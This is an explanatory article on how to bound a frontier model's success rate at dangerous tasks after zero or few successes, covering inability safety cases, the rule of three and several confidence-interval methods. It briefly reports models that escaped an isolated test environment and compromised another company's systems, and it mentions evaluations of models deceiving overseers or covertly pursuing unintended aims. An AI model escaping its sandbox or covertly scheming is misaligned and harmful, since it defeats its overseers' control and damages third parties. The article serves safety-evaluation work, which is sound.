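# Zero-success confidence bounds and trial counts for ruling out a dangerous capability

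## What is being claimed when a model is said to lack a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests mainly on their most advanced models ("frontier models") and mainly before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body of large AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers.

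*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on someone's path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not supply the centrifuges needed to do it.

Evaluators can rarely test the harm itself, since no laboratory can ask an amateur to build a weapon with a model's help. Instead they use proxy tasks, which are problems they can set safely and whose results should track the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. In cybersecurity the common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The model either finds the string or does not, so a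 program can score the result. In what follows, a task is one such problem, an attempt is one run at it, and a suite is the set of tasks that an evaluator uses.

Many developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Under these frameworks, a developer must add the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks those capabilities, so it has a practical reason to show that the model fails. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

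### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning an inability argument, which claims that the system is not capable of some harmful act, even without any safeguards. It is one way to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The paper contrasts it with a control argument, which claims that the existing safeguards stop the model, and a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model could do the harmful thing but reliably will not. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest of the three to argue, and they judged in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or not. UK AISI, the British government institute that helped to write the template, likewise says in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses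 a capability evaluation to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument.

The template starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and narrows it to one that can be measured. The evaluator picks the easiest routes to harm, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, on the reasoning that a model that cannot manage these will not manage harder ones. The evaluator then uses capture-the-flag suites as a proxy for the ability, sets a score that represents the next level of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice, and reports that the model did not exceed it.

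Google DeepMind has since made an inability argument for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and based part of its case on proxy tasks.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as binary, so a claim with supporting evidence counts as true, and they leave assigning probabilities to later work. UK AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the level that would count as dangerous. Neither gives a rule for how confident a developer can be after a given number of failed trials.

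### One success against many failures

If a model completes a task once, it can complete the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as a lower bound on capability, meaning the model can do at least this much. In a July 2026 case recounted by CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. That one incident was enough to show that the models had this capability.

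The success has to be genuine. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the weight of a reproduced success depends on the false-positive rate of the procedure that found it. If the procedure wrongly reports a success one time in 100, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the ability exists by 100. Barnett and Thiergart add that skill at the tasks in a test suite may not carry over to the real world.

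A run of failures can make high success rates implausible, and longer runs can do the same for lower rates. But ten failures in a row don't show that a model lacks the ability, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of 50 on average will fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time.

A success is always the stronger evidence on whether an ability exists at all, but Kaur shows that it is not always the stronger evidence on how often the ability appears. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts to learn whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. The evaluator should expect about five harmful outputs at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A clean record and a record with one harmful output both favour the lower rate, since both fall below what either rate predicts, but by Kaur's calculation the clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence. If both rates were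 ten times lower, the single harmful output would carry more evidence, because a clean record would be the most likely result at either rate.

### Three claims that sound alike

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory gives a model 20 attempts at breaking into a test server, and all 20 fail. The laboratory's policy allows release without extra safeguards if the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. Someone at the laboratory might report that no success was observed, that the success rate is below 5%, or that the model cannot break into the server.

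If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, "no success was observed" describes only those 20 attempts. The statement is true if they were scored correctly, but it does not imply that a 21st attempt would also fail. Statistical writing often calls such a record a zero-success result.

"The success rate is below 5%" is a claim about *p*, the probability that one attempt under stated test conditions achieves the dangerous task. Kaur warns against treating a rate of this kind as a property of the model alone, since it also depends on the scoring rule, how the evaluator sampled the tasks, the threat the evaluator had in mind, and elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out the model's best performance. The 5% figure is the threshold, written *p*₀, and the evaluator wants to show that the success rate is below it. (Safety frameworks also use the term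 "capability thresholds" for descriptions of a dangerous level of ability, which are usually not numbers.) With enough trials, the laboratory can support a claim that *p* is below *p*₀.

No number of trials can prove that a model is unable to do something, partly because any run of failures, however long, would be likely at some success rate above zero. A model with a success rate of 0.1% will fail all 20 of 20 attempts about 98% of the time, and all 1,000 of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time.

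Saying that a model "cannot" do something also makes a claim about every prompt, tool and later modification, but the trials sample only one set-up, and weak elicitation can hide an ability that the model has. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early catalogue of arguments for the safety of AI systems, uses GPT-2 as an example of a model so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, developers have difficulty ruling out that later additions to a model will make it dangerous, so the paper recommends a large margin of safety before anyone relies on inability.

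Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. Their argument concerns what the model could do under the best elicitation, so it is compatible with a statistical upper bound on how often the model succeeds under the elicitation the evaluator actually used. They allow an exception for human misuse. Evaluators who are better than any attacker at eliciting a model's abilities could, in principle, infer from their own failure that attackers would fail too, but Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of their day did not meet this condition.

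A true claim that the rate is below 5% can still mislead readers who take it to mean that the model cannot do the task. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, points out that even when the success rate is low, an attacker may be able to afford enough attempts to succeed. A model with a 4% success rate would satisfy the invented laboratory's policy, but an attacker who could retry 50 times without consequence would have about an 87% chance of getting in at least once. If each attempt cost $10, the attacker would spend an average of $250 per success. Whether 5% is the right threshold is a judgment about risk that the statistics cannot settle.

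### When do failures license a claim about the rate?

That leaves the laboratory's middle option, the claim that *p* is below 5%. To judge it, treat each of the 20 attempts as a trial, that is, as one scored attempt that the evaluator can treat as independent of the others. (Twenty runs at one and the same server may not deserve that treatment, but grant it for now.)

The natural model to worry about is one whose success rate is exactly 5%, since it sits on the threshold and ought not to pass. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.95, and so it fails all 20 with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. The same sum for other success rates gives this:

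| True success rate | Chance of 20 failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1.2% |

A model right on the threshold would produce the laboratory's result, twenty failures in twenty trials, more than one time in three. A much safer model, with a 1% success rate, would produce it only about 2.3 times as often, so the result does little to distinguish the two.

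The confidence level, chosen in advance, sets how unlikely the result must be under a given success rate before the evaluator can reject that rate. At 95% confidence, the evaluator rejects a rate only if a model with that rate would produce so few successes less than 5% of the time. (This 5% limits the risk of error and only coincidentally equals the laboratory's threshold, which is a success rate.) A model with a 5% success rate would produce so few successes 36% of the time, so the evaluator cannot reject that rate. The test was too small to establish that the model's rate is under 5%, but this does not show that the model is dangerous, because its true rate may well be 1% or zero.

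The upper bound is the highest success rate that the evaluator cannot reject at the chosen confidence level. Zero successes become less likely as the success rate grows, so an evaluator who can reject one rate can also reject every higher rate. The test therefore supports the claim "below *p*₀" if and only if the upper bound is below *p*₀. In the laboratory's case, the table shows that the bound lies between 10% and 20%, because the evaluator can reject 20% but not 10%.

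All this guards against false clearance, which means declaring a model below the threshold when its success rate is at or above it. (Kaur calls this "false certification".) If the laboratory cleared any model that failed all 20 trials, it would clear a model with a success rate of exactly 5% in 36% of tests, and a model with a rate of 10% in 12% of them. An evaluator who waits until the 95% upper bound drops below the threshold keeps that risk at or below 5%.

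The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would lie at or above the true rate. Statisticians call this share coverage. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is safe, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

Published confidence intervals are either one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error above the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher for the same data. The one-sided bound fits the question of whether a success rate is too high, because the lower end is irrelevant to that question. Bounds below are one-sided at 95% confidence unless otherwise stated.

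Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* sets the problem up the same way, as a one-sided test of whether *p* is below *p*₀, given the number of independent trials and successes. They applied the test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities rested on too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The invented laboratory's 20 failures are likewise too few to support its 5% threshold. They do support a weaker claim, with a threshold somewhere between 10% and 20%, which can be estimated mentally with the rule of three.

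## How does the rule of three turn zero successes into an upper bound?

The laboratory whose model failed 20 trials out of 20 knows so far only that its upper bound lies between 10% and 20%. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error does not help because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed success rate. When that rate is zero, the estimated uncertainty is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency-medicine journal, noted that the common approximate methods fail when a study records no adverse events, and that researchers often reported no interval then. However, an exact bound takes only a few lines of algebra, because the probability of a run of failures is simple to calculate.

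### The exact bound

By the same multiplication that gave 36% for a success rate of 5%, a model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), and so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the laboratory, *n* is 20. The 20th root of 0.05 is about 0.861, which puts the bound at 13.9%. A model with that success rate would fail all 20 trials 5% of the time. (This is the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers records with some successes.)

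Because this is a "95%" bound, it is easy to write 0.95 where 0.05 belongs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), a pair of letters to a statistics journal, contains this error. Browne gave the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*), and the statisticians he was writing to corrected it in their reply. With 20 trials, the wrong formula gives 0.26%, which is more than 50 times too low. This is the success rate at which a model would fail all 20 trials 95% of the time. It fits the data very well, but much higher rates are also consistent with 20 failures.

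### The shortcut

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Cook, in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, justifies this with the series for the logarithm, which for ln(1 − *p*) runs −*p* − *p*²/2 − *p*³/3 and so on. At a success rate of 1%, for example, the logarithm is −0.01005. Replacing ln(1 − *p*) with −*p* and rounding 2.996 to 3 leaves *np* ≈ 3, or

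*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound after *n* trials with no successes is about 3/*n*. Both simplifications raise the answer, so 3/*n* is always above the exact bound.

| Failures in a row (*n*) | Exact bound | 3/*n* | Shortcut too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 3.2% |
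| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |

(The last column gives the error as a share of the exact bound.)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 trials, although at 20 they see no substantial difference between the rule's 15% and the exact 14%. Browne called the rule a poor estimate below 20 trials and proposed 3/(*n* + 1.7) instead, which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upward. From four trials on, his version is slightly below the exact bound, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim, but the error is tiny. With 20 trials it gives 13.8%, and a model with that success rate would fail every trial 5.1% of the time instead of 5%.

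The rule is accurate enough for checking someone else's claim in your head. If a developer reports 50 failures and says that the success rate is below 2%, the rule gives an upper bound of 6%, so the failures alone don't support the claim. Near a threshold, the exact bound is worth computing, which any spreadsheet can do. After 29 failures, for example, the exact bound is 9.8% but the rule gives 10.3%, so an evaluator with a 10% threshold who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that the test had not met it.

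### Other confidence levels

The 3 in the rule comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For another confidence level, an evaluator replaces 0.05 with 1 minus that level. At 99% confidence, the exact bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), and since ln 0.01 is −4.61, the shortcut becomes 4.61/*n*. The laboratory's 20 failures then give an exact bound of 20.6%. At 90% confidence, the shortcut's numerator is 2.30 and the laboratory's exact bound is 10.9%.

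Many published intervals use 3.69 instead of 3. R-bloggers' *Example 10.8*, for instance, gives the upper limit of the 95% interval after no events as 3.69/*N*. This comes from the two-sided interval, which allows an error of only 2.5% at the upper end, and ln 0.025 is −3.69. Bland's *Detecting a single event* also uses the two-sided interval and obtains an upper limit of 8.8% for 40 cases without an event. The one-sided 95% bound would be 7.2%.

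The two conventions are easy to confuse. Conroy (2008), answering a question about no events in 1,000 cases, compared the rule's 3 per thousand with the 3.7 per thousand he got from the statistics program Stata, and called the match "close enough". But Stata's figure was labelled as a one-sided 97.5% limit, so nearly all of the gap came from the difference in confidence level rather than from the approximation.

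GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a two-sided "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence after zero successes, because a success rate cannot be below zero and the 2.5% set aside for the lower end goes unused. To get the one-sided 95% bound from software that reports two-sided intervals, one can request a 90% interval and use its upper end.

The evaluator has to choose between the conventions before seeing the results. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, used to switch to the one-sided limit only when the count was zero. It stopped doing so in 2007 because, for some true rates, fewer than 95% of the resulting intervals contained the true rate. For example, if the true success rate is just above 3/*n* in a large test, the mixed method misses it about 5% of the time because there are no successes,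 and about another 1% of the time because there are so many that the lower limit is above the true rate. An evaluator who plans from the start to report only a one-sided upper bound avoids this problem.

### A rule for doctors

The rule became well known through medicine, where researchers often have to report that nothing has gone wrong yet. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, list the article's examples: a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial that found no major side effects, an eye practice with no glaucoma patient under 23, and an airline that had never had a fatality. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit the 1983 article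 with proposing the rule. The rule is probably older, since *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent in their example causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. This is 12 times the known risk of the standard agent, so the report cannot show that the new agent is at least as safe.

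Keyhole surgery was spreading fast in 1995, and surgeons were claiming series of operations without a death or even a complication. That year, Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Under the rule, those bounds correspond to about 750 and 25 patients, respectively. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendix removal on the basis of a single such study.

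They also warned that a high bound from a small series does not mean that its surgeons injure more patients, because the bound is high only because the series is small. Similarly, a model that has failed all 20 of its trials has a far higher bound than one that has failed all 200, even if the two are equally harmless.

*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examines how well the rule holds in small samples and proposes alternatives. According to Winkler and colleagues, one alternative is 3/(*n* + 1), which comes from treating every success rate as equally likely before the test. For ten failures it gives 27.3%, between the exact bound of 25.9% and the rule's 30%.

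### What the 95% means

The bound of 13.9% is the highest rate that the laboratory's data have not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. For a single best guess after zero events, Quigley and colleagues use 2/(5*n*), which gives 2% for 20 trials. Drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to set the frequency category of a side effect that never appeared in trials and was found only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using an upper bound this way can make such side effects look more common than they are.

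Treating the upper bound as the actual rate can also lead a cautious analyst to underestimate a danger. Winkler and colleagues describe a case from their own families, in which the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test was experimental and had produced about 13,000 correct negatives before her, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate was at most 0.023%. Anyone who used that figure to be careful would have given the girl about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Their own estimate of the false-positive rate, which also drew on medical experts, was lower and gave her about a 5% chance.

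The 95% refers to coverage, which is how often the bound lies above the true rate. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* checked this by simulating a production line. Each run tested items until the first defect and computed 3/*n*, where *n* was the number of good items before the defect. Over 10,000 runs for each of three true defect rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, about 95% of the bounds lay above the true rate.

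The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not how sure a laboratory with 20 failures can be that its model's success rate is below 13.9%. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run 20 trials on a model with a success rate of 14%. About 49 will see no successes and report a bound of 13.9%, and all 49 will be wrong. The other 951 will see at least one success and compute a higher, correct bound, so the procedure is still right more than 95% of the time.

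The number of misleading clean records therefore depends on which models the laboratories test. If 990 of the 1,000 models have a 14% success rate and the other ten have a rate of zero, the tests will produce about 58 clean records, and about 48 of them will come from models whose rate is above the reported bound. If instead ten models have the 14% rate and 990 have a rate of zero, fewer than one clean record in 1,000 will come from a model whose rate is above the bound. In both cases, every laboratory with a clean record reports the same 95% bound.

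For this reason, as Cook explains, standard ("frequentist") statistics does not allow the claim that *p* is "probably" below 3/*n*. It treats the success rate as a fixed unknown number, and only the data as subject to chance. Even people who teach statistics make this mistake. GraphPad's guide, for example, refers to a "2.5% chance that the true proportion is higher than the upper limit". Quigley and colleagues word it correctly for a hospital with no cardiac arrests among 100 patients, where a risk as high as 3% would have produced so few events 5% of the time. The laboratory could likewise write that a model with a success rate of 13.9% or more would fail all 20 trials at most 5% of the time.

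Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule to mean that if none of *n* patients had a bad reaction, it is still quite possible that three of the next *n* will. So if the laboratory's model has failed to break into the server 20 times, it is still quite possible that it will succeed three times in the next 20 attempts.

### What the formula takes for granted

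The derivation multiplies 1 − *p* by itself *n* times, which assumes the same success rate in every trial. An evaluator may instead make one attempt at each of 20 tasks of varying difficulty. The bound still holds for the average success rate across those tasks, because failing every trial is less likely with unequal rates than with equal rates that have the same average. For example, a model that succeeds 0% of the time on one task and 20% on another fails both 80% of the time, whereas a model that succeeds 10% of the time on each fails both 81% of the time. But the success rate on any one task could be much higher than the average, and a single failed attempt at a task only gives an upper bound of 95% for that task.

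The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt tested. In reply to a reader, Cook explained that finding no typos in 200 pages gives a bound of 1.5% on the share of pages with a typo, while finding none in 200 sentences gives the same bound on the share of sentences with one. If an evaluator stops each attempt after ten minutes, the bound applies to ten-minute attempts. It doesn't bound the model's success rate for ten-hour attempts.

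Multiplying the probabilities also requires independent trials. If all 20 attempts were certain to have the same outcome, the laboratory would in effect have one trial, and its upper bound would be 95% instead of 13.9%.

Finally, every recorded failure has to be a real one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when a study reports none. If the laboratory's scoring program missed half of all successes, 13.9% would be an upper bound only on the rate of detected successes, and the model's true success rate could be as high as 27.8%.

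## Which bound should be reported after no successes or only a few?

Suppose the laboratory's model had broken into the test server once in its 20 attempts. The laboratory would still need an upper bound on the success rate, but the zero-success formula would no longer apply. Several other methods work for any number of successes, but they can give different results. For the original record of no successes in 20 attempts, their upper bounds range from 0% to 13.9%.

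### The textbook interval

The interval in most introductory textbooks starts from the observed success rate, p̂ = *x*/*n*, where *x* is the number of successes in *n* trials. It then adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which estimates how much p̂ would vary from one test to the next:

p̂ ± *z* √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*)

The value of *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% upper bound, where the evaluator only adds the margin of error to p̂. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which p̂ roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve when *n* is large enough.

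With no successes, p̂ is zero, so this interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, however many trials the evaluator ran. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens with real benchmarks. On a 20-question test of whether language models can use software tools, some textbook intervals had no width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The formula still gives too low an upper bound after a success. For one success in 20 trials, it gives 5% plus 1.645 times 4.9%, or 13.0%. This is lower than the exact bound of 13.9% for a model that never succeeded in 20 trials.

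Adding trials does not always improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% textbook interval when the true rate is 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from the 15% of tests with exactly one success. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/*n*, which is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so at 592 the interval no longer contains the true rate.

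Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The error is much larger near zero than that average suggests. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 trials produces no successes 37% of the time, and the interval is then 0% to 0%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Brown and colleagues point out that, for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls toward zero as the true rate does.

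### The Clopper-Pearson bound

In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published an interval that applies the reasoning behind the zero-success formula to any number of successes. The upper bound is the rate *p* at which a model would produce *x* or fewer successes exactly 5% of the time. Written out, *p* solves

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over *k* from 0 to *x*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials succeed. For *x* = 0, only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains, which is the zero-success formula.

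For one success in 20 trials, the equation has two terms:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05

The evaluator can solve the equation by trial and error. The left side is 6.9% at a success rate of 20%, which is too high, and 2.4% at 25%, which is too low. At 21.6%, the model would have no successes 0.8% of the time and exactly one success 4.2% of the time, for a total of 5%. So a single success raises the laboratory's upper bound from 13.9% to 21.6%.

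Statisticians call this bound "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true success rate, so the risk of false clearance is at most 5%.

The risk is usually less than 5%, because successes come in whole numbers. Suppose an evaluator runs 70 trials and has a threshold of 5%. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% would have no successes in 2.8% of such tests, and at most one in 12.9% of them. The evaluator can clear only models with no successes or also clear those with one, and neither rule gives an error rate of exactly 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound always leads to the cautious rule, which has an error rate of 2.8% in this case.

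### The Wilson bound

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes the standard error, which the textbook formula estimates from the observed success rate p̂. Wilson's method calculates the standard error for each candidate rate *p* as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), its value if *p* were the true rate. The evaluator rejects *p* if it is more than *z* of these standard errors above p̂.

With no successes, p̂ is zero, so the evaluator rejects *p* when

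*p* > *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* > *z*²(1 − *p*)/*n*. The highest rate that survives is

*p* = *z*²/(*n* + *z*²)

Squaring the one-sided *z* of 1.645 gives 2.71, so the bound is 2.71/(*n* + 2.71). For the laboratory's 20 failures, the bound is 2.71/22.71, or 11.9%.

With *x* successes, the same steps lead to a quadratic equation, and the upper bound is

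*p* = [*x* + *z*²/2 + *z* √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

For one success in 20 trials, the numerator is 1 + 1.35 + 1.645 × 1.275 = 4.45, and dividing it by 22.71 gives an upper bound of 19.6%.

The Wilson bound stays above zero even when no trial succeeds, but it is still an approximation. It relies on a symmetrical bell curve, whereas the distribution of the number of successes is lopsided when the rate is low, because the number can't go below zero. After no successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 11.9%. A model with that success rate would fail all 20 trials 7.9% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound implies.

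### Bounds from a prior

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The bound is the rate below which 95% of the updated ("posterior") distribution lies. Unlike the other methods, this one lets the evaluator say that the true rate is below the bound with 95% probability, but someone who rejects the prior need not agree.

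An evaluator can build outside evidence into a prior, but two priors are common when the bound should depend mostly on the test results. The uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *x* successes in *n* trials, the posterior is a standard distribution called Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1). The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the 95% point of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*), so the uniform prior gives the same upper bound as Clopper-Pearson would with one extra failure. With no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is 13.3% for the laboratory.

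The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does, and its posterior is Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½). For the laboratory's 20 failures, it gives an upper bound of 9.0%. Much of the difference comes from the prior. Before any trial, the uniform prior gives a 5% chance that the success rate is below 5%, while the Jeffreys prior gives a 14% chance. In a test for a dangerous ability, the Jeffreys prior therefore starts out favoring the reassuring answer that success is rare.

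### How far apart are the bounds?

These are the one-sided 95% upper bounds from each method:

| Successes | Textbook | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 of 20 | 13.0% | 21.6% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 18.0% |
| 2 of 20 | 21.0% | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| 3 of 20 | 28.1% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.4% |
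| 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 of 100 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 of 100 | 4.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| 3 of 100 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

With 20 trials and a 5% threshold, the laboratory could clear its model only by using the textbook formula, and any model with no successes would pass. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% has a 36% chance of recording no successes in 20 trials.

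With 100 trials, the other four methods would all let the laboratory clear a model with no successes or one, but not a model with two. The textbook formula would also let it clear a model with two successes, and a model with a success rate of exactly 5% has two or fewer about 12% of the time.

For large *n*, the first success raises the Clopper-Pearson bound by more than half, from about 3.0/*n* to 4.7/*n*. The bound is about 6.3/*n* after two successes and 7.8/*n* after three. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, also estimates that the first success makes the interval about 50% wider, but he compares a one-sided bound of 3/*n* with a two-sided interval from the Jeffreys prior that ends at 4.7/*n*. The one-sided Jeffreys bound, used in both cases, doubles from 1.9/*n* to 3.9/*n*.

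### The case against the exact bound

Much of the statistical literature advises against the Clopper-Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice in practice, unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues also consider it too wide and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for language-model evaluations.

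Critics of the exact interval object that its coverage can be well above 95%. An interval that contains the true rate 99% of the time is wider than a 95% interval needs to be, which makes the test less informative. In *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) found that exact intervals tend to cover the true rate too often and textbook intervals too seldom, while the Wilson interval's coverage stays close to the stated level even in very small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals also stayed close to the stated level at all four sample sizes.

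For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger tests they prefer a simpler method, which they named after Agresti and Coull. Its usual 95% version adds two successes and two failures to the results and then applies the textbook formula. When no trial succeeds, this method gives a higher, more cautious upper limit than the exact Clopper-Pearson method. After 20 failures and no successes, the two-sided Agresti-Coull interval ends at 19.4% and the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval at 16.8%.

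Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the choice between exact and approximate intervals as a trade-off between guaranteed coverage and interval length. The exact interval guarantees at least the stated coverage for every possible success rate. A shorter, approximate interval can have the stated coverage on average, but its coverage may be lower than stated for some rates. How much the guarantee matters depends on how the evaluator will use the interval.

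### Does the advice apply to ruling out a capability?

Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation is a poor guide to very low success rates. It drew the true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, so only about one in 20 was below 5%. The design also favours the uniform-prior interval, which always has the right coverage on average when the true rates come from that same distribution.

They did test other rates. In one set of simulations the true rates averaged about 17%, and the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, though the problem shrank with more data. In another set they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. The 95% rate is relevant here because swapping successes and failures turns it into 5%. They report much the same pattern as before, but for two-sided intervals.

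A two-sided interval can miss the true rate by lying entirely below it, which makes a model look safer than it is, or entirely above it, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Coverage counts both kinds of miss together. Liu and Kott warn in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* that a good two-sided method may make a poor one-sided bound, because too many misses at one end can offset too few at the other. An evaluator trying to rule out a capability is concerned only with intervals that lie below the true rate.

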